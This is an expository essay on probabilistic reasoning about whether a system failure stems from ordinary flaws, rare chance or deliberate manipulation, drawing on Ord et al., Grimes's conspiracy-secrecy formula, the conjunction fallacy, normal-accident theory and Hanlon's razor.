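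*Rejoinder*, part of a debate among statisticians, defends the view that one failure refutes a claim of "never". Navarro had objected that a law with one exception may be closer to the truth than a model that treats every failure rate as equally likely. Both are right, because one failure rules out "never" but not "almost never". But a cautious assessor can lose her confidence in both. Suppose she is 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, but has no evidence about where below. In the worst-case method of Salako and Muhammad, the most pessimistic reading of her belief can put the whole 90% on a rate of exactly zero. One failure then reduces that confidence to nothing, and no later run of successes can restore it.

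### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Makers can rarely measure a very low failure rate. As Feynman noted, a run of perfect flights shows only that the rate is probably less than one in the number of flights so far. So makers calculate it, and their calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem in a formula. Let X be the bad event, and let A mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then:

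P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true, and is the only one of these quantities that a safety report normally gives.

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The risk from a flawed argument is therefore 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported risk. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

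A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply dosing errors in 1–2% of cases, and a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong. Many of those statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, so these figures aren't rates of dangerous mistakes. Ord and colleagues also set fraud aside and took most retractions to be due to honest errors, but Fang and colleagues later found that misconduct caused more retractions than error did.

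Their main example is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. An influential analysis put one such risk at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety argument did have a flaw, because it took the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe anything else. The accelerator had been running for five years before anyone pointed this out. The corrected estimate was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always mean that the danger was greater.

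*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) adapts the argument for courts and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. It is hard to see how any argument for so low a probability could be reliable enough for the exact number to matter.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has very little room to fall. A second, independent argument can't remove all doubt, but it reduces it, because both arguments would have to be wrong. Some tiny probabilities can be trusted, such as the odds of winning a lottery, but a lottery is a simple device that its operators understand completely, and few safety systems are that simple or that well understood.

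P(X | not A) is the hardest quantity to estimate. Nobody knows what number to use for the end of the world, but estimating it for ordinary safety systems is easier because similar systems have failed before. For example, the investigator had 10% doubt about the gate, so even before it failed, she should have expected it to fail about once in 92,000 uses, not once in a million.

The record of nuclear reactors gives some idea of how wrong careful calculations tend to be. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, report calculated rates of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. There were actually three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. They warn that statistics based on so few events are unreliable, and the record doesn't rule out the higher rate, which gives about a 19%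 chance of three or more events in 15,000 reactor-years. The lower rate gives a chance of about 0.05%, so it can hardly have been right for reactors in general.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared predictions with experience for spacecraft, reactors and other systems. They found that the risks that analysts had missed or underrated were commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. But they accept that the Fukushima accident may have been a rare escape, because one accident of its kind cannot rule that out.

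A careful analysis is therefore more likely to be wrong by a factor of about five than by the factor of 100 in the gate example. If the flawed gate fails once in 200,000 uses, one failure in 10,000 uses favours imperfection over rare escape by only about 5 to 1, compared with 37 to 1 before. But flaws of that size are much more common, so the investigator should start with more than 10% doubt about the analysis.

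### The 25-standard-deviation losses

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, tried to explain why one of the bank's funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. He said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how widely results usually vary. The safety system here was the mathematical model that should have warned the bank about large losses.

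*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare a daily loss of 25 standard deviations would be if losses followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under that assumption, a loss of at least two standard deviations would happen on about one trading day in 44, and a loss of at least five on about one day in 14,000 years. A 25-standard-deviation loss would happen about once in 10^135 years, far less often than the once in 100,000 years that a commentator had suggested at the time.

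A defender of the bank could point out that real markets have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are much more common than on a bell curve. Dowd and colleagues agree but call this irrelevant, since the probability of the loss would be negligible even if it were 10^100 times higher. They dismiss the point too quickly, because on one standard fat-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years of trading. But anyone who makes this defence admits that the bell curve was the wrong model, which makes the explanation ordinary imperfection rather than a rare escape.

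*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" (ten standard deviation) event, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 on a bell curve. Suppose someone had given odds of a million to one in favor of the bell curve, and the alternative gave the loss only a 1 in a billion chance. After the loss, the odds would favor the alternative by more than 100 million to one.

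### Evidence too uniform to be true

Makers often support a stated rate with a long series of good results. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a series can become less convincing as it gets longer. In one example, a police line-up, each witness has a 52% chance of picking out the suspect if he is guilty and about a 13% chance if he is innocent. But 1 line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and then each witness has a 90% chance of picking him, guilty or not.

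If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Adding more witnesses who agree lowers it, to about 52% with thirteen. Thirteen people would hardly ever all agree in a fair line-up, so their agreement mainly shows that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues note that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

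Safety records can have the same problem. A working scanner that raises a false alarm on 1 item in 500 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 5,000 items in a row without one. Even if only 1 scanner in 1,000 has its alarm unplugged, the odds are about 22 to 1 that a scanner with this record is one of them, so the record is a poor basis for estimating how often a working scanner raises false alarms.

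Gunn and colleagues' most extreme example comes from cryptography, where software often has to check that a number is prime. The Rabin-Miller test catches a number that isn't prime with a probability of at least 3/4 in each round, so after 64 rounds the chance of missing one is at most 4^−64, or about 3 in 10^39. But a fault in the computer's memory can change a single bit of the program and make it accept every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program that has been in memory for a month without error correction. If f is that chance and k is the number of rounds, the true failure rate is:

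4^−k × (1 − f) + f

This is Ord and colleagues' formula again, where f is the chance that the argument is unsound, and failure is certain if it is. The failure rate never falls below f, however many rounds the program runs, and f is more than 2^80 times the calculated rate. If the program ever accepted a bad number, a memory fault would be a far better explanation than bad luck in the test. The fault could also be deliberate, because an attacker can sometimes change protected memory by writing to the cells next to it.

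### When a failure should point to manipulation

Deliberate manipulation becomes a serious candidate when the other two explanations are both very improbable. For the gate, which failed once in 10,000 uses, the weight of manipulation (its prior times its likelihood) is about 0.0003.

Suppose first that we are certain the stated rate is right. At 1 in 1,000,000, rare escape has a weight of about 0.0099 and the probability of manipulation is about 3%. At 1 in a billion, the weight of rare escape falls to 0.00001 and the probability of manipulation rises to about 97%. Manipulation and rare escape are equally probable when the rate is about 1 in 33 million.

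That 97% depends on being certain of the stated rate. The next table keeps the stated rate at 1 in a billion and adds a small chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Imperfection | Rare escape | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 3% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,200 | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 0.2% | 7% |
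| 1 in 10 | 99% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

If there is even about a 1 in 1,200 chance that the system is worse than its makers say, imperfection is as probable as manipulation. Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation is not unreasonable, although few such mistakes would hide a flaw this large.

If a flawed gate would fail only once in a million uses, the chance that the gate is flawed would have to be about 3% for imperfection to be as likely an explanation as manipulation. If the stated rate were wrong by only a factor of five, imperfection could not be as likely, because even a gate certain to have that flaw would have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing in 10,000 uses. So someone who suspects manipulation has to rule out a gross error in the makers' figure, but doesn't have to show that the figure is exact.

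Earlier use of the gate can help with that. If the investigator starts with a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 49,000 earlier uses without failure would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,200. With more uses than that, manipulation would be the more probable of the two explanations. But those uses count only if they took place under the same conditions as the failure. A gate with a perfect record could still jam in its first hard frost.

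## How much less probable does a manipulation plan become with each thing that must go right?

In the gate example, anyone who tried to make the gate fail had an assumed 30% chance of succeeding. People who would rather blame carelessness than malice, a habit called Hanlon's razor, often object that a plan of manipulation has too many variables to work. They could mean that the plan has many steps that must all succeed, so it would probably have failed. Or they could mean that the theory that there was a plan has many assumptions, which its supporters can adjust until it fits whatever happened. This second objection can apply even to a plan that would have been easy to carry out.

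### Steps that must all succeed

A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true. Under the conjunction rule, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A) or P(B), because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true. The rule holds whether or not A and B are independent (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

The rule gives only an upper limit. The probability that a whole plan works is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability s, a plan of n steps works with probability s^n.

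| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If manipulating the gate took ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the posterior probability of manipulation would fall from 0.6% to about 0.2%. With a 50% chance for each step, it would fall to about 0.002%.

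The number of steps means little, because it depends on how finely someone divides the plan. Getting into a building could be one step with a probability of 50%, or two steps with a probability of 71% each, which also multiply to about 50%. But a sceptic who gives every step 80% out of habit can make any plan look very unlikely by dividing it further. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes a similar problem with counting the assumptions of a scientific theory. One can always define a new symbol that stands for all of them, which reduces the count to one.

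An investigator should multiply her prior by the plan's chance of success only if that prior is the probability that someone *tried* the plan. A base rate taken from past failures, such as the 7% for pilot murder-suicides, already includes the chance of success.

### Why a detailed plot seems more probable

Tversky and Kahneman showed how easily people break the conjunction rule. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

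The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, but this misreading may explain only part of the effect, and probably not most of it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students to rate the probability of each statement separately, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The share fell to 57% when the simpler statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. Training helped more than the rewording did. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

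The result for Linda has been replicated, but the effect doesn't appear with every description. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2021 study that found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she does a bank teller. Adding a plausible cause or motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman, Mr P., who had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation. Some ranked how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, and others how likely it was that he had killed one "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than Mr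 P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second group. Yet the killing with a stated motive had to be less probable, because he could have killed an employee for other reasons.

Anyone who tells a story of manipulation will be tempted to add such details. Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer who fills in guesses about motive or method may make a case more convincing, although each guess can only lower its probability. People may be especially prone to this when the story fits their worldview. PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction* (2021) describes a study in which people with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more conjunction errors about coronavirus conspiracies, and more religious people made more of them about miraculous healings.

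Discovering a detail is different from guessing one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a guard jammed the gate on purpose, and a 2% chance that he did it because a rival firm paid him. If she finds an unexplained payment in his bank account, both probabilities should rise. The second may rise much more, but it can never exceed the first.

### Theories that would fit any outcome

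A theory that could fit any outcome can't give a high probability to the one that occurred, because its probabilities for all the possible outcomes have to add up to 1. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, expresses the cost as an Occam factor, after the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. When a theory has an adjustable part, its likelihood is roughly:

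likelihood ≈ likelihood with the best setting × Occam factor

The Occam factor is the share of the settings the theory allowed beforehand that still fit once the evidence is in.

Suppose the gate fails once in 100 days, on one of the five frosty ones. The failure had a 1 in 5 chance of coming on that day if the gate has a flaw that jams it only in frost, but a 1 in 100 chance if a saboteur was equally likely to strike on any day. The date of the failure is therefore 20 times more probable under the frost flaw than under sabotage.

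Inventing a reason for the date after the failure doesn't make the sabotage theory as a whole any more likely. Suppose a supporter says the saboteur picked that day because fewer guards came to work in the cold. This version predicts the date perfectly, so its likelihood is 1. But the supporter could have invented a reason for any of the other 99 days, so if nothing singled that day out in advance, the Occam factor is 1/100 and the likelihood of the whole theory is still 1 in 100. It would be higher if someone had warned before the failure that the guards were short-staffed in cold weather and that a thief was likely to notice.

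No separate preference for simple theories is necessary, because Bayes' rule automatically penalises needless complexity, as Murray and Ghahramani (2005) explain in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*. The penalty applies to every kind of explanation, including faults as well as plots. Scorzato's example of an assumption that can rescue any theory is a fault, namely that the measuring device malfunctioned on a certain day. Somebody who says only that the gate must have had some flaw also gives each day a probability of 1 in 100, so the date favours neither flaw nor sabotage.

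### Testing the argument from many steps

The argument against manipulation usually goes like this:

- The plan needed many steps.
- The steps were independent, and each could easily have gone wrong.
- The planner had only one try at each step and could not change the plan.
- Therefore the plan would almost certainly have failed, and manipulation is not a serious explanation.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he thought that few conspiracies succeed because few things turn out exactly as people intend.

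Many manipulation plans need only a few steps, though. The co-pilot of the Germanwings airliner had to wait until he was alone in the cockpit, keep the other pilot out and crash the aircraft. Someone who wants a scanner to miss an item may only have to unplug its alarm. Such acts are rare because few people want to do them, and a low prior already accounts for that. An insider's plan tends to be short because he already has access an outsider would need several steps to get.

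Steps are seldom independent either. Suppose half of all would-be manipulators are insiders, who have a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, and the other half are outsiders, who have a 5% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying that across ten steps gives 0.1%. But an insider has about a 60% chance of completing all ten steps and an outsider has almost none, so the average chance of completing the plan is actually about 30%, roughly 300 times higher.

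Dependence between steps can also make a plan less likely to succeed. If breaking a lock sets off an alarm, the next step's chance of success might fall from 50% to 10%, which would lower the chance of completing both steps from 25% to 5%.

The assumption that the planner can't adapt is often the weakest part of the argument. If the planner gets up to three tries at a step with a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting through it is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. Over ten such steps, the retries raise the overall chance of success from 0.1% to 26%. The planner may also be able to wait for a better day or find another way in.

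But each failed try may give the planner away. If each has a 10% chance of exposing the plan and ending it, the 26% chance of success falls to about 15%, and at a 50% chance of exposure it falls to about 1.5%. Failed tries also leave traces. A planner who completed all ten steps in this way would have failed between five and six times on average. Finding no sign of earlier attempts is therefore evidence against a long plan with many retries, but not against a short plan that worked the first time.

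### One plan or any plan

Even if every premise is true of one particular plan, the conclusion about manipulation in general doesn't follow. The probability of manipulation is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways someone could have done it, counting each possible case once, so showing that one way is absurd removes only that way's share of the total.

The gate's 30% could come from a mixture of plans in which every step has a 50% chance:

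| Steps in the plan | Share of attempts | Chance that the plan works | Contribution to the 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Ten-step plans make up a quarter of the attempts but only about 1 in 1,200 of the successes, so proving that nobody could have carried one out hardly changes the probability of manipulation. If somebody did arrange the failure, there is a 92% chance that the plan had one step.

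Someone who claims only that there was some plot can add up the probabilities of many possible stories, but has to admit that the evidence for any one of them may be poor. If they claim to know how the plotters did it, they have to defend that particular story, with all its details.

The probabilities of explanations that exclude each other also can't add up to more than 100%. It is reasonable to give two such plots 10% each, but not 90% each. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) reanalysed eight studies in which 8,590 participants rated theories, including that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death. When the ratings were treated as probabilities, the strongest believers in conspiracies had a 91% probability of breaking the 100% limit.

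### Accidents need many conditions too

The foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright probably needed live virus in the waste water, broken pipes, heavy rain and missing biosecurity measures, all at the same time. If needing many things to happen together makes a plan improbable, it seems it should make an accident improbable too.

Each added condition also makes a particular accident less probable, but many different chains of events count as an accident. A chain of five independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If 5,000 such chains could make the gate fail, and they seldom occur together, the probability that at least one occurs is about 5%. A planner usually aims at one result and has far fewer ways to reach it.

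Tversky and Kahneman suggest why this is easy to miss. When people imagine scenarios, they tend to overrate an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a successful plan, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways.

A fair comparison still has to describe manipulation and accident at the same level of detail. Manipulation looks too improbable when one exact plan is compared with accidents of every kind, and too probable when manipulation of every kind is compared with one exact chain of accidents.

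The reply is also weaker when the result is very specific, because most accidents would have produced some other result. In the gate example, before any evidence about timing, the two kinds of accident (ordinary imperfection and rare escape) were together about 164 times as probable as manipulation. Suppose the gate failed while a van full of cash was outside, and a manipulator would certainly have chosen such a moment. If a cash van was there for 500 of the gate's 10,000 uses, an accidental failure had a 5% chance of coinciding with one, and the odds against manipulation fall to about 8 to 1. If a cash van was there for only one use, the odds become about 61 to 1 in favour of manipulation.

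This works only if the investigator would have considered cash vans important before she knew when the gate failed. After a failure, she can usually find some way the timing suited somebody.

### Can the plotters keep a secret?

A plan with many participants works only if all of them keep quiet. They may have to do so only until the failure happens, but if investigators still don't know the cause years later, the participants have kept the secret for years.

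Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, gave an influential version of this argument. One of his examples was the theory that federal agents were involved in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, quotes him as finding it "impossible to believe" that not one of the agency's local staff would have told anybody, even a lover or a relative. Keeley also thought that such theories tend to grow. When investigators and journalists find nothing, believers have to explain why, often by adding them to the plot. The theory then requires more things to be true and involves more people who might talk.

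Keeley accepted in *Of conspiracy theories* (1999) that some conspiracy theories, such as the one about Watergate, are warranted, and that no rule can separate them from the others before anyone looks at the evidence.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on the argument. His formula for a plot of constant size is:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the probability that the plot has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know about it, and p is the probability that any one of them gives it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The probability that all N keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen at random and that any one of them exposes the plot.

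He estimated p from three secrets that came out. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret was exposed.

| Secret | People | Years | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
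| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes used the lowest value, about 1 in 245,000, to favor the plotters. He applied it to the theory that NASA faked the moon landings, with N = 411,000, the agency's peak employment. The probability that all 411,000 people keep quiet for a year is 0.99999591^411,000, or about 0.186, which leaves 0.814 expected leaks a year. L reaches 95% when 0.814 × t is about 3.0, which takes 3.68 years.

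### What is wrong with the formula

Three days after publication, a reader pointed out an error in how the paper handled plots whose members die or leave (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes's curves for the total probability of exposure rose and then fell, although a plot that has been exposed can't become secret again. He had treated the number of people left at any time as if it had been the number all along. For 5,000 plotters whose number halves every ten years, his curve peaked at 12% after 14 years, while the correct curve rises to about 30% and stays there.

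Grimes accepted the point, and the journal's editor replied that the error had understated the risk of exposure. The error doesn't affect the moon landing figure, which assumes a constant number of people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a corrected formula that adds up the risk over time as the number of people changes.

Another defect of the constant-size formula is that its answer depends on the unit of time. It allows at most one expected leak per unit, so with years as the unit, even a plot of a billion people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In his 2021 paper, Grimes worked in weeks and found that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks, whereas the yearly version gives about 3.1 years. If leaks can happen at any moment, the moon landing figure should be about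 1.8 years rather than 3.68. This defect also makes the formula overestimate how long plots stay secret, though it makes almost no difference for small plots.

The three source cases are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few and that the numbers of people are guesses. The figure for PRISM, for example, is the agency's entire staff. Hagen adds that Grimes could use only plots that were exposed, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. He also reports the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's objection that none of the people who exposed these secrets had been conspirators. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals.

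Hagen also doubts that all 411,000 NASA employees would have had to know about a faked landing, and suggests that a few hundred might have been enough. With 300 people and the same p, reaching 95% would take about 2,400 years. But if only a few of the surveillance agency's staff knew about PRISM, the estimate of p is too low. If both headcounts are 1,000 times too high, the true p is about 1,000 times higher, and reaching 95% still takes 3.68 years. Hagen's objection therefore works only if NASA could have kept a fake among a much smaller share of its staff than the surveillance agency did with PRISM. That may be so for some plots, but the formula can't be used to determine whether it is.

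Hagen criticises Grimes for counting the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when penicillin was available, though it began in 1932. Using a duration of 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and raises the moon landing figure only to about 4.6 years. Hagen argues that the case still refutes Grimes because thousands of people kept a secret for 40 years, but the case shows only that such secrecy is possible, not that it is likely.

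His objection that leaks are not always enough seems stronger. In 2006, an AT&T technician revealed that the telephone company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Edward Snowden provided proof in 2013. So when an investigator says that nobody has talked, someone may have talked and not been believed.

### Small plots

With the p Grimes chose, his formula gives a plot of 1,000 people a 4% chance of being exposed within ten years, and the chance doesn't reach 50% for about 170 years. This hardly supports his claim that plots of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. He got the 1,000-person limit by asking when the risk first exceeds 5%.

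Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret*, calculates that a plot of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. He concludes that no version of the secrecy argument rules out small plots that don't need to grow. He also disputes Keeley's claim that plots have to grow, because plotters can mislead investigators without recruiting them.

For ten people, the result depends almost entirely on p:

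| Chance that each person gives the plot away in a year | Exposed within 10 years | Time to reach 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 245,000 (Grimes's lowest) | 0.04% | 73,000 years |
| 1 in 4,100 (Grimes's highest) | 2.4% | 1,200 years |
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 31 years |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 7.5 years |

The 73,000-year figure is not credible, because it would require people to keep secrets far better than they do in ordinary life. Grimes chose a low p to show that huge plots would fail even if their members were extremely discreet, so it can't be used to show that small plots would succeed. His three cases also all involved large institutions, which makes them a poor guide to how well ten people who planned something together would keep it secret.

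Ten years of silence can still be used as evidence in Bayes' rule. If ten people arranged a failure and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of giving it away, the chance of the secret lasting ten years is 38%. If nobody arranged it, silence was certain, so the silence favours an innocent explanation by about 2.6 to 1. For 411,000 people with Grimes's p, the ratio is about 3,400 to 1. Ross points out that the secrecy argument does not address the evidence that believers offer. That evidence could easily outweigh a factor of 2.6, and one clear tool mark could be enough.

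## Is it right to assume ordinary imperfection until shown otherwise?

Many investigators don't calculate anything. They assume that a failure had an ordinary cause, and change their minds only if the evidence forces them to. This habit can mean at least four things:

- A high prior: ordinary imperfection is usually the most probable explanation before anyone looks at the details.
- A null hypothesis: the investigator keeps ordinary imperfection as the working explanation until the evidence is strong enough to give it up.
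- A burden of proof: people who allege manipulation have to prove it, and people who deny it don't have to prove anything.
- A policy: treating failures as ordinary has better results on the whole, even if it is sometimes wrong.

Someone can accept one of these without the others. Jurors must acquit a defendant unless the prosecution proves its case, even if most people who stand trial are guilty. A bomb squad treats an abandoned bag as a bomb, although almost no abandoned bags are bombs. Misconduct accounts for more retracted biomedical papers than error does, but a journal may still require an accuser to prove it.

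### What a null hypothesis can show

The statistician Ronald Fisher made the null hypothesis a standard tool in the 1930s. In his method, a researcher starts with a hypothesis such as "this drug has no effect". She then calculates the probability of getting results at least as extreme as hers if the hypothesis were true. If that probability is very low, by convention below 5%, she rejects the hypothesis. Otherwise she keeps it, but Fisher insisted that an experiment can never prove a null hypothesis true.

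Before the Challenger accident, for example, the space shuttle had flown safely 24 times in a row. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA's managers believed, the probability of that record was 99.98%. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 it was 79%, and at a risk of 1 in 10 it was 8%. A test at the usual 5% significance level would not have rejected any of these figures, so someone could have chosen any of them as the null hypothesis and kept it.

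A null hypothesis can be less probable than the alternative even when a test fails to reject it. Suppose fraud is twice as common as error among retracted papers, and a statistical check flags 30% of the fraudulent papers and 5% of the honest ones. If the check doesn't flag a paper, the odds of fraud to error fall from 2:1 to about 1.5:1, so the probability of fraud is still about 60%.

Ordinary imperfection is also an awkward null hypothesis in Fisher's sense, because his method needs a hypothesis precise enough to give the results a probability. Rare escape is precise enough because it comes with a stated failure rate, but "the system has some flaw" is not until someone says how large the flaw is. So when investigators call ordinary imperfection their null hypothesis, they usually mean only that they will believe it until they have a good reason not to, and whether that is sensible depends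 on the prior.

The prior also determines how strong the evidence for manipulation has to be. In the gate example, the evidence would have to be about 164 times as probable under manipulation as under an accident to make manipulation the more probable explanation. For the crash of a Western-built jet, a ratio of about 13 would be enough if the prior is the 7% share of pilot murder-suicides in the 2010s. A fixed standard such as Fisher's 5% doesn't account for this difference.

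### Why safeguards fail together

The main reason for a high prior on ordinary imperfection is that complicated systems can fail badly without anyone trying to make them fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve there stuck open, and a light on the control panel misled the operators into thinking it had closed. Someone had also left the valves for emergency cooling water shut. Perrow thought such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

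Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, reached a similar view from the study of patient safety. Hospitals, power stations and transport systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault seldom causes a disaster. But these systems are so complex that they always contain several faults. Staff regard each fault as minor because it does no harm alone, and the faults change as people repair some and introduce others. Disaster happens when a few of them combine. Cook says that reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier near-accidents.

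People can easily underestimate how often safeguards fail together. Suppose a laboratory has five safeguards, each of which is out of action 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are out at any given moment is 1 in 3.2 million. Now suppose each is still out 5% of the time overall, but during 1% of the time, perhaps in holiday weeks when few people are at work, each has a 50% chance of being out. The chance that all five are out at once is then about 1 in 3,200, or 1,000 times higher. Someone who assumed independence would find the coincidence incredible and might suspect deliberate manipulation.

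There are also a great many organisations with checking tools, careful staff and automatic tests. Each of these safeguards fails occasionally, so somewhere all of them will fail on the same day. If 10,000 laboratories like this one each needed their safeguards once a year, all five would be out of action at about three of them each year.

Cook's argument is a strong one against inferring a plot merely because several safeguards failed. But it doesn't establish how high the prior should be, because Cook gives no failure rates and the argument applies much better to a complex system like a hospital than to a simple one like a padlock. It also makes finding a fault weaker evidence of an accident, because if complex systems always contain faults, investigators will find some after sabotage too. Suppose they find faults after 95% of accidents and 85% of acts of sabotage. Finding one then favours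 an accident by only about 1.1 to 1. To learn more, they have to show that the fault they found would have produced this particular failure.

### Hanlon's razor

The best-known version of the habit is Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) knew of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examined it directly when they wrote *Hanlon's Razor*. They restrict the rule to errors that either malice or stupidity could plausibly explain, and read it as advice not to blame "a moral defect when it can be adequately explained by an epistemic one", meaning a defect in what someone knew or how they reasoned.

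They use both words broadly. Stupidity includes lapses of attention and believing false information that would have misled anyone. Malice includes greed and indifference as well as the wish to do harm, so it covers more than deliberate manipulation. If a manager skips maintenance to save money and the gate then jams, he has a moral defect, but the failure still counts as ordinary imperfection because he didn't want the gate to jam.

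One argument for the razor is that it makes our judgments more accurate:

- In some conflicts, people's negative judgments of each other's morals are systematically biased.
- If so, following the razor can make those judgments more accurate.
- Therefore, following the razor can make people's judgments more accurate in those conflicts.

Ballantyne and Ditto accept the first premise for the sake of argument, and the evidence they cite for it is fairly good. In one study, people who knew that someone had both a good and a bad motive tended to expect the bad motive to be the main one. In another, people thought their own group acted more from love and the opposing group more from hate.

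They doubt the second premise. The razor would improve accuracy across a wide range of conflicts only if stupidity were more common than malice in them, and they see no good reason to believe this. In a disagreement, one side may not be mistaken. Some people err mainly because they are bad, and others because they are both bad and foolish, as Richard Nixon arguably was when he sent burglars to the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist.

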